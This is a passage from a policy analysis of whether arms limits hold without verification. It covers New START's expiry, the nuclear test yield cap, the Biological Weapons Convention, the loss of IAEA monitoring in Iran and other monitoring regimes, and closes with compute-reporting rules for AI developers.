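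The usual American test of verifiability is whether militarily significant violations can be detected in time. By that test, the warhead cap was arguably still verifiable in 2024, though the State Department did not say so. It called Russia's possible breach of the cap a "serious compliance concern" and said it could not certify compliance. But in the same report, it found no strategic imbalance that endangered American security, and it did not find that Russia's violations threatened national security. It also conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number of warheads.

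These findings need some caution because the supporting details are in classified annexes and the public wording depends partly on what officials wish to emphasise. The report for 2024 is dated 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration left office, and the Trump administration issued the report for 2025. The phrases "may have exceeded by a small number" and "not significantly exceeded" could describe the same evidence.

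Satellite analysts could also draw on unusually good information from nine years of inspections and twelve years of declarations, including how many warheads Russia normally put on each type of missile. That information becomes less useful as Russia replaces missiles and submarines. The Deep Cuts paper expected confidence to fall over time, and three years may be too short to show how far it will fall.

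When the United States raised its concern, most recently in December 2024, Russia repeated that it would respect the caps but declined to discuss the matter or supply information, although doing so could easily have settled some of the doubt. By then Russia had been saying for almost two years that it was withholding data for political reasons, so its refusal is weak evidence that it was over the limit.

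Russia had a different problem in verifying American forces. Launchers are easier to count than warheads only when both sides agree on which launchers to include, and Russia disputed the conversion of some American submarine tubes and bombers. The United States was well below the warhead cap but met the launcher limit only by leaving these out. Satellites could count the submarines and bombers but could not confirm how American engineers had altered them.

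### Putin's offer and the expiry

In 2021 the parties used the only extension that New START allowed. On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for one more year after the treaty ended. The offer included no verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In effect, he proposed to continue the arrangement of the previous two and a half years with only a political promise in place of the treaty.

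Donald Trump said in October that the proposal sounded "like a good idea". But in an interview published on 8 January 2026, he said of the treaty, "if it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement. NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear risks, records both remarks. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States never formally answered the proposal. The treaty expired on 5 February.

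The lack of inspections does not seem to have been the main American objection. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, says that Washington did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own, and would consider a new agreement only if China joined. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, claimed that the United States let the treaty lapse because it was ready to use its capacity to expand its deployed forces. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and Gatilov had an interest in blaming Washington, but his claim is compatible with the American position on China. The United States could have added 131 warheads under the old cap, but it could reopen the converted submarine tubes only if it was free of the launcher limit or took other launchers out of service.

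On 7 February, in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a successor. The deal briefly suggested that an informal limit might survive, though it was vaguer than a promise to keep to 1,550 warheads. On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, denied that there was any "gentlemen's agreement" to observe the old limits, saying "I know of no such agreement," according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

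Neither government appears to have confirmed the deal afterwards. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (5 August 2026), published six months after the expiry, cited a source who said the two countries were holding no dialogue and Russia saw no point in offering further initiatives. By October, Kommersant was reporting that the two countries had neither a formal treaty limiting their arsenals nor an unspoken understanding. The reported deal may have been a conversation that officials never turned into a commitment, or one that the two sides understood differently.

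After New START expired, Lavrov said Russia would continue to observe the treaty's limits if the United States did the same, according to an Antiwar.com article, *State Department Official*. Russia would have to judge whether American forces were still within the limits without data, inspections or any American statement that they were. It could also say at any time that the United States had not met the condition, and nobody outside the two governments would be well placed to disagree.

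In October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the lack of any legal framework was "extremely dangerous" and called for negotiations to start soon, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. He also said future talks could not ignore British and French weapons. Trump had said the day before that he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping.

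The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). It did not mention negotiating a treaty to reduce arsenals. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

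### Did the caps hold because they were separable?

Inspections stopped in 2020 and reports in 2023, and Russia apparently made no large breach of the limits before the treaty ended. This could mean that limits can hold without verification. But these limits may have held because neither country could exceed them quickly or had much reason to try. If so, the case is weak evidence about whether limits can hold without verification when a government wants to break them.

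A cap can be tested only where it restrains someone. Russia's 540 deployed missiles and bombers were so far below the cap of 700 that it would probably have stayed under it without a treaty. The same is true of the American warhead total. The limits that mattered were those on Russian warheads and American launchers, because each country was right up against its limit. Russia is unlikely to have reached 1,549 warheads by chance. It had evidently planned its deployments around the cap, so the cap was restraining it, at least until the suspension.

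Russia and the United States may have stayed within the launcher limits because they couldn't expand quickly, since new missiles and submarines take years to build. That doesn't explain why they would stay within the warhead limit, because both countries keep warheads in storage that crews could load onto existing missiles. *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* (Korda, 2023) warned of the possible result two weeks before the suspension. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller told a congressional committee around the time of the expiry that Russia could pull ahead if the United States began a race to load extra warheads. If she is right, Russia could have gone well over the warhead cap during the three years of suspension, but it seems to have chosen not to.

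The cap may have survived because Russia did not much want to exceed it. Russia Matters, a Harvard project that collects expert opinion, reports an argument from some Russian officials and analysts that keeping the caps did Russia little harm. It avoided an arms race that Russia could not gain from economically, and it let Moscow present itself as responsible and equal to the United States. Extra warheads would also have been of little use in Ukraine. These are good reasons for restraint with or without inspectors.

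Russia's reasons for restraint also depended on the United States being able to detect a violation. A Russian buildup would have started an arms race only if Washington had detected it and responded, and a reputation for restraint is worth little if nobody can tell whether the restraint is real. American satellites could apparently still have detected a large violation, so the New START record gives some support to separating a limit from inspections and data exchange, but very little to separating it from verification altogether.

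The treaty's fixed end date may also have helped keep the caps in place. Russia promised to respect them only for the treaty's remaining three years, and either country could prepare for a larger force in the meantime. A promise of that length is easier to keep than an indefinite limit that no one can check. When Putin offered to extend the caps for another year, the United States did not commit to doing so.

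The two countries' behavior since February 2026 would be a better test. If Russia's deployed warheads have stayed near 1,549 with no treaty in force, its own interests probably explain most of its earlier restraint. If the number has risen, the cap was limiting it even without inspectors. But the State Department's annual reports ended with the treaty, and NTI points out that Congress and the public lost a regular source of information on Russia's forces as a result.

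## How have other limits fared without working verification?

New START was a mild test of whether limits hold without working verification, because neither the United States nor Russia had much reason to exceed its caps. Four other agreements have had mixed results. From 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union apparently kept to a cap on the size of their nuclear tests, though each had to judge the other's explosions from thousands of kilometres away. The Moscow Treaty's limits also apparently held, though it relied on inspections under another treaty, which then expired. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors, and a very large secret weapons programme went on despite it. Iran promised not to build nuclear weapons and for decades let inspectors check its uranium, but they have not seen its most sensitive stocks since June 2025, so nobody outside the government can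 tell whether it is keeping its promise.

### The cap on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT). According to the memoir *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), officials wrote the treaty in about three weeks and printed it with a blank for the threshold. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the number in Moscow. The cap was a real constraint. Both countries had carried out many tests above it in the previous decade, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House paper.

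The treaty's original protocol required the two sides to tell each other about the rock at their test sites and the yields of a few past explosions, but only when they ratified the treaty, which neither did for many years. In 1976 each separately announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For the next fourteen years the limit rested on these two political promises, an arrangement much like the one Putin proposed for New START in 2025.

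Each side therefore had to estimate the other's yields from abroad. An underground explosion sends pressure waves, called P waves, through the Earth to seismometers on other continents. Seismologists convert the height of the wave into a magnitude on a logarithmic scale, where one extra unit means a wave ten times as large. For explosions in similar rock, magnitude rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the yield:

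*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, *b* is the slope of the line, and *a* depends largely on the rock at and beneath the test site. To estimate a yield, an analyst solves for *Y*, which gives *Y* = 10^((*m* − *a*)/*b*). The analyst must first determine *a* and *b* from explosions of known yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained in Physics Today that the United States had published enough yields to determine both numbers for its own site in Nevada. It had no such figures for the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan.

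The upper mantle under the Nevada test site is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk lets more of it through. The same explosion therefore produces a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada, a difference seismologists call the magnitude bias. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet test without correcting for this bias will overestimate the yield.

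Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.75 and the bias is 0.35 magnitude units. The uncorrected formula then inflates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440 kilotons. Correcting for the bias removes most of the error, but only if the analyst knows the bias accurately. If the correction is off by up to 0.1 magnitude units in either direction, the same test could appear to be anywhere from about 110 to 204 kilotons.

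In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit in several tests. Many seismologists disagreed because they thought the administration was correcting too little for the bias in seismic yield estimates. In 1988 *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with the limit. Some estimates were above 150 kilotons, as one would expect if a country often tests close to the limit and others measure its tests imprecisely.

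The dispute was also circular. American doubts about Soviet compliance were a reason not to ratify the treaty, but the Soviet Union did not have to provide the data that would have improved American estimates until the treaty was ratified.

The two governments got round this problem in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Each let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The visitors lowered a cable into a hole close to the nuclear device. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing showed how powerful the explosion was. This method, called hydrodynamic measurement, doesn't depend on how the mantle affects a distant signal. The experiment also gave seismologists explosions of known size to test their formulas against.

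At about the same time, Ringdal and Marshall (1989) estimated yields for the Shagan River area of Semipalatinsk, using all 96 explosions that international catalogues recorded there between 1965 and 1988. They combined P-wave magnitudes with two other measures of an explosion's size. Ringdal (1989) compared some yields released by the Soviet Union with Norwegian recordings of Lg waves, which travel mainly through the crust, and found that Lg waves could give very accurate estimates. P waves were less consistent, because the bias differed between the north-east and south-west of the test area. A single correction for the whole Soviet site would therefore have been slightly wrong almost everywhere on it.

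The two governments agreed new protocols in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the new rules allowed seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, as well as hydrodynamic measurement. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so there was little left to check on its side when the treaty took effect.

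The cap on Soviet tests therefore seems to have held without on-site verification for as long as it mattered. The main harm was that the Soviet Union, which had kept its yields secret, was accused for several years of violations it had probably not committed. The cap had a great advantage over most arms limits because no country can hide a 300-kiloton explosion from the world's seismometers. Nobody doubted that the tests had taken place, and the two sides disagreed only about their size.

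### Fourteen months with only the Moscow Treaty

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification provisions, so the United States and Russia relied on the inspections and data exchange under START. These continued to work for seven years, but START was due to expire in December 2009.

The US government knew this was coming. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*, the Bush administration had initially preferred to extend some of START's monitoring informally rather than negotiate a new treaty. The Obama administration chose a new treaty but couldn't finish it in time. The Washington Times (2009) reported that negotiators then spent weeks trying, and failing, to complete a legally binding "bridging mechanism" to cover the gap. The two governments instead pledged to keep working together "in the spirit" of START.

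New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, fourteen months after START expired. During those months, routine inspections and the exchange of data on strategic forces stopped, and American monitors left the missile factory at Votkinsk. The only remaining limit on American and Russian strategic warheads was in the Moscow Treaty, and neither side could have broken it yet because it was not due to take effect until the end of 2012.

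The United States and Russia had implemented the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) smoothly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, and had skipped some of the planned consultations because they had so little to discuss. But outsiders had a poor idea of how many warheads Russia had deployed. In January 2010 experts estimated that Russia had close to 2,600 deployed strategic warheads, and Russia had published no figure of its own, according to NTI's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)*. Russia reported 1,537 in its first declaration under New START, in February 2011.

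The two figures measured different things, so the difference between them does not mean that Russia had removed a thousand warheads in a year or that the experts had miscounted so badly. New START counts each bomber as carrying one warhead, however many weapons it can hold, while independent analysts usually count the weapons assigned to it. The Moscow Treaty did not define which warheads counted, so the two sides had no agreed basis for counting during the gap, and more inspectors would not have solved that problem.

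Some people expected the gap to do more damage. In *Close the Verification Gap* (August 2010), Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, warned that without New START each side would "rapidly lose insight" into the other's forces and spend more on modernisation and hedging, meaning preparation for the worst the other side might be doing. He was urging the US Senate to approve the treaty, so he had a reason to stress the danger. The Senate approved it that December, so his warning was never tested.

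The case is weak evidence that limits can work without verification. Both countries were already shrinking their forces, START inspectors had spent fifteen years learning what Russia had, and the two presidents signed New START only four months into the gap. Governments that expect inspectors to return within a year or so have little reason to start hiding warheads, because they would have to explain the extra ones in the first declaration or hide them from the first inspection.

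### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Almost 190 states have joined, but the treaty has never had inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was also one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty.

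The Soviet government enlarged its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical and research body but did much of its work for the military. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. It was the largest known violation of the Convention, and it continued until the early 1990s, for most of the treaty's first two decades.

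Other governments had one strong clue, an outbreak of anthrax that killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and raised the matter in 1980, but it had no right to visit. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues traced the outbreak to a military facility. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the facility during the day, and that sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on only one day that fitted the timing of the outbreak.

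Outsiders learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's most senior managers, left for the United States in 1992. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year and ordered an end to it. Britain, the United States and Russia then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s without reaching Russia's military laboratories. The US government still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme.

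In 1986, while the Soviet programme was running, the parties agreed to send each other annual reports on topics such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They added more topics in 1991, including past weapons programmes. The Convention does not require these reports, and nobody checks whether they are true. In most years before 2020, fewer than half of the parties sent one, and participation has since risen to a little over half. The Soviet Union took part from the beginning but still concealed its programme.

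A biological programme is also much harder to see from outside than a missile force. The same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a satellite photograph shows only the building. The Convention bans biological agents according to their quantity and purpose, so even an inspector inside the building might have to judge what the staff intended. In 2001, this was one reason the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have introduced declarations and visits. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined violator and would expose commercial and defence secrets. They may have been right about some sites, but the Soviet programme depended on large production plants whose size was hard to explain, and a right to short-notice visits would at least have made it far more awkward to run.

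The lack of verification may even have encouraged the Soviet violation. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union had no reliable way to confirm this. Alibek later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he visited former American sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. If his superiors believed the same, some may have regarded their work as a response to American cheating, though others probably just wanted the weapons.

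In January 1984, a Reagan administration report accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the test limit and of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme. The charge about testing was probably wrong, but the one about biological weapons was right. Both relied heavily on secret intelligence, and a member of Congress without access to it would have struggled to tell which to believe.

### Iran and its missing uranium

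Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and has had a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1974. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment and added much closer monitoring. Iran later ended the extra monitoring and then most ordinary inspections, but its promise under the treaty not to make nuclear weapons stayed formally in force.

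#### What continuity of knowledge means

Inspectors track nuclear material much as auditors check a warehouse. They measure the stock, add what the plant produces, subtract what leaves, and compare the result with what they find on the next visit. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. Together, these measures create an unbroken record of what material exists and where it is, called continuity of knowledge.

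If the record breaks, inspectors can't simply restart it when they return. They can weigh all the material a state shows them, but they no longer know how much there ought to be. Suppose inspectors return to Iran and find 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, when their last estimate was 440.9. The missing 40.9 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, could be under rubble, in a part of the process that nobody has measured, or in a hidden store.

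#### The cameras, 2021–2022

The United States left the 2015 deal in 2018, and from May 2019 Iran abandoned its own commitments step by step. In a letter reproduced by the IAEA (2021), Iran announced that on 23 February 2021 it would stop a list of "voluntary transparency measures". They included the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors access to more places and information, and the monitoring of workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities. The IAEA has told Iran many times that this notice is a legal obligation under the safeguards agreement, not a voluntary measure.

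In a joint statement published by Iran Watch, Iran and the IAEA agreed that ordinary safeguards inspections would continue "fully and without limitation". As a compromise on the extra monitoring, cameras and other instruments would keep recording, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. The IAEA (2022) explained that this was meant to let inspectors recover continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the deal. Iran had promised to hand over the recordings in that case, according to the Arms Control Association.

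Iran suspended reporting in an unusually careful way. It withheld the recordings without destroying them, so the agency could in principle have filled the gap in its record later. Iran also kept something to bargain with. The arrangement was weak because Iran held the recordings and could end it at any time.

The arrangement began to fail before it ended, when some of the data from a centrifuge workshop was lost. The IAEA concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about the production of rotor tubes and bellows, two essential centrifuge parts. It still hoped to use the remaining recordings to check Iran's eventual declarations for consistency. In June 2022 the agency's board criticised Iran for failing to cooperate with an investigation, and Iran asked the agency to remove the monitoring equipment. Inspectors removed 27 cameras and other monitors between 9 and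 11 June, according to the IAEA (2022).

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that a gap in monitoring would make the Iran nuclear deal harder to revive because "no one can go into an agreement without knowing what your baseline is," as quoted by the International Crisis Group. A new cap on centrifuges would need a starting number, and only Iran would know it. The IAEA conceded in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it would never restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

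Inspectors could still check Iran's enriched uranium, because ordinary inspections continued for another three years. They were still at the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025. They knew that Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at its three declared enrichment plants, and they had watched it build up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, above the 2015 deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. But they did not know how many more centrifuges Iran had made and put somewhere else.

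#### What inspectors lost after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

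Grossi's response resembled the American position on New START. He said that a domestic law could not change Iran's international obligations and that the safeguards agreement remained in force, according to UN News (2025). The agency went further in later reports, denying that Iran can suspend the agreement "under any circumstances". Iran replied in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, claimed that Iran had a legal right to suspend its safeguards duties but had not yet used it, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* by Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah. Iran was by then refusing access to nearly every site, so the distinction made little practical difference to inspectors.

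In September 2025, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran said the agreement was over on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding more information. Further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. Since then, Iran has let inspectors visit the Bushehr nuclear power plant a few times but none of its other declared facilities.

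By June 2026, the IAEA could no longer provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It didn't know how many centrifuges Iran had, whether Iran was still enriching, or exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan was. Iran had told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to examine it on the day the attacks began.

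The agency's last estimate was that Iran had 9,040.5 kilograms of enriched uranium, in the chemical form that centrifuges use, on 13 June 2025. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60 per cent, and inspectors had physically verified all but 8 kilograms of that. A new report on 13 November 2026 did not update these figures. The agency still could not locate the 440.9 kilograms or the rest of the uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of the material.

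The smaller stock matters far more. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, as its rough measure of what one bomb needs. The 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs. Most of the enrichment work is also done. Natural uranium has about 138 other uranium atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 60 per cent, only two remain for every three atoms of uranium-235, and removing most of those would produce the 90 per cent material that weapon designers prefer.

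The two gaps in the record make each other worse. The attacks destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). Inspectors can't judge whether Iran has enough spare centrifuges for a small hidden plant, because they don't know how many it has made since 2021. They lost their record of centrifuge production when the monitoring equipment was removed in June 2022.

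Satellites are a limited substitute for inspections. In February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show whether people were moving uranium, clearing rubble or guarding the site.

None of this proves that Iran has broken its promise. Iran denies seeking a bomb, and Najafi blames the loss of continuity of knowledge on the attacks rather than on Iran. The attacks do explain how the gap began, since the agency stopped inspections because Israel was bombing the sites. They are a weaker explanation for why Iran has provided no written account of the uranium for more than a year and has not admitted inspectors to most of the undamaged facilities. Iran says the information could help an attacker.

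On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China, which can veto any action there, opposed the referral, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The system meant to respond to missing information has so far produced a formal complaint, and the United States and Israel have responded with force outside that system.

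### What separates these outcomes?

The cap on nuclear tests seems to have held for fourteen years without inspectors. Grossi told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that agreements without the agency's verification "do not stand up to scrutiny" (IAEA, 2026), but he was talking about Iran, and the claim is too strong as a general rule. Three conditions explain much of why the test cap fared better than the ban on biological weapons: how much outsiders can see, how much a state gains by cheating, and how quickly it can turn a violation into a serious threat, usually called the speed of breakout.

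| Limit | What outsiders could see | Gain from cheating | Speed of breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150-kiloton test cap | Every large test, with an uncertain yield | Modest | Slow, as a new weapon needs years of work after a test |
| Moscow Treaty, 2009–2011 | Launchers, but few warheads | Small | Months to load stored warheads |
| Biological weapons ban | Buildings, and one accident | Large, if secret | Fast, once production plants exist |
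| Iran's pledge | Damaged sites and traffic, but not uranium | Very large | Possibly weeks to enrich the uranium, longer to build a weapon |

The test cap benefited most from the visibility of explosions, which other countries can detect whether or not the country responsible reports them. The United States lacked a way to calibrate its instruments, and one shared experiment largely provided it. A fermenter or a canister of uranium gives off no comparable signal. Declarations and visits provide nearly all the useful information about these, so little remains once they stop.

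The gain from cheating depends partly on secrecy. A country that tested a 300-kiloton warhead would learn something useful, but its rival would detect the test and could respond in kind. A secret biological arsenal was more attractive because the other side did not know it needed to respond. The gain also depends on the weapons a country already has. Iran's first few bombs would change its security far more than another hundred warheads would change Russia's, and being attacked twice may have made those bombs look more valuable.

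The faster a party can break out of a limit, the more harm a gap in the record can do. If a violation would take years to matter, outsiders can accept learning of it late and in little detail. American analysts could tolerate fourteen months without START inspections because a large new missile force would have taken much longer to build. The IAEA's practice with highly enriched uranium is much stricter. In 2025, after two and a half months without access, it described verification as already overdue.

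These conditions can favor different outcomes, and four cases are too few to show which matters most. The biological ban differed from the test cap in all three, so comparing them cannot show whether better visibility alone would have saved the ban. Iran has been at war for much of the period since inspections stopped. The attacks interrupted the inspections and gave Iran a reason not to resume them, so Iran is a poor guide to what happens when a state ends inspections in peacetime.

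The four cases are also not a random sample, because each was chosen for having produced disputes, documents or a clear gap in verification. That leaves out limits that states have quietly kept with nobody checking, as well as any violations that nobody has discovered. A researcher compiling such a list in 1978, the year before the Sverdlovsk outbreak, might well have put the Biological Weapons Convention among the limits that were holding without inspections.

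## Can reporting and monitoring work without a limit?

Reporting and monitoring can work without a limit, mainly by keeping one state from misreading what another is doing. States have exchanged information on nuclear explosions, missile launches and troop movements in this way for decades. No government has capped the compute used to train AI, and the laws that use a compute threshold mostly require developers to disclose information.

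### Explosions, missile launches and armies

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in November 2023. The treaty's monitoring network is operating even though the ban is not in force. About nine-tenths of its planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories are working. The stations detect shaking in the ground, sound in the sea and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to Vienna, where analysts compile lists of events for all the signatories.

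The network's legal basis is provisional. In 1996 the signatories created a Preparatory Commission to have the system ready when the treaty took effect. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, and the Commission continues in its preparatory role. Countries host the stations by arrangement with the Commission. Russia kept its stations running after it withdrew its ratification.

On 9 October 2006 North Korea, which had never signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device with a yield of less than one kiloton. More than twenty seismic stations recorded the explosion, although the network was little more than half built. The seismic signal alone could not prove that the explosion was nuclear, because a large stack of conventional explosives would have produced similar waves. About two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that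 nuclear fission produces, in an amount consistent with a release from North Korea.

By then the UN Security Council had already imposed sanctions. North Korea had announced the test itself, so the network mainly confirmed it independently, which was most useful to governments with few instruments of their own. The data also has civilian uses. Tsunami warning centres receive it, the stations tracked radiation from the Fukushima accident in 2011, and underwater recordings helped searchers look for a lost Argentine submarine in 2017.

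Nuclear test monitoring does not operate entirely without a limit, because most nuclear powers have promised not to test, and only North Korea has announced a test since 1998. But the test ban treaty is not in force, which matters when a state is accused of breaking its promise. In February 2026, American officials accused China of a small secret test in June 2020. The Vienna organisation replied that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two tiny events, twelve seconds apart, which were too weak for it to determine the cause. If the treaty had been in force, a party could have requested an on-site inspection, which needs 30 votes on a 51-member council that has not yet been set up.

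The 1988 agreement on missile launches, which Russia said it would keep to when it suspended New START, has the narrower purpose of helping each side tell a test from an attack. Washington and Moscow must give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, stating the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. A crew that sees a launch on its screens has only minutes to judge what it is, and a notice lets the crew match it to a launch it expected.

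But notice of a launch has to reach the radar operators. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after warning Russia and many other countries, but the warning never reached the Russian operators. Boris Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was harmless.

Launch notices have probably lasted because the sender needs them at least as much as the receiver does. A state that tests a missile does not want its rival to mistake the test for an attack. When Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, the Kremlin said it had sent Washington an automatic warning thirty minutes earlier, although it did not think the agreement required one. China, which has no such agreement with the United States, also gave some notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September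 2024.

The Vienna Document has fared much worse. It is a political agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. Each state sends the others a yearly account of its forces, accepts up to three inspections a year and gives 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops. At 13,000 troops it must also invite observers. The document limits how often a state may hold very large exercises, but not the size of its forces. Other states used the information to judge whether an exercise was genuine and to plan their own forces without guessing at everyone else's.

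At first, Russia found ways around the Vienna Document's thresholds. It held large exercises without advance notice, which the document allows if the troops themselves have had no warning, and it reported 12,700 troops for its 2017 Zapad exercise with Belarus, just below the level at which observers are mandatory. In March 2014, armed men turned back foreign officers who tried to enter Crimea on a visit arranged under the document. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia to explain the troops near the border. Russia did not answer, and invaded that month. In 2023 it stopped sending its annual data.

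Ukraine's request also shows the weakness of reporting without a cap on forces. A 1990 treaty had limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons in Europe, but Russia suspended it in 2007 and NATO governments had never ratified its updated version. In 2022 Ukraine could therefore complain that Russia had failed to explain its deployment, but could not argue that the deployment itself was unlawful because it exceeded an agreed ceiling. Satellite images had already shown the troops to the world. The Vienna Document could help a willing state reassure its neighbours, but it did little about Russia's preparations to attack.

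### What AI developers must tell governments

The first American attempt at compute reporting lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to demand reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order also covered computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second. On the rough figures used earlier, a cluster of that size would need about 100,000 H100s and could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three weeks. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 to make the reports quarterly but never finished it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

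The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

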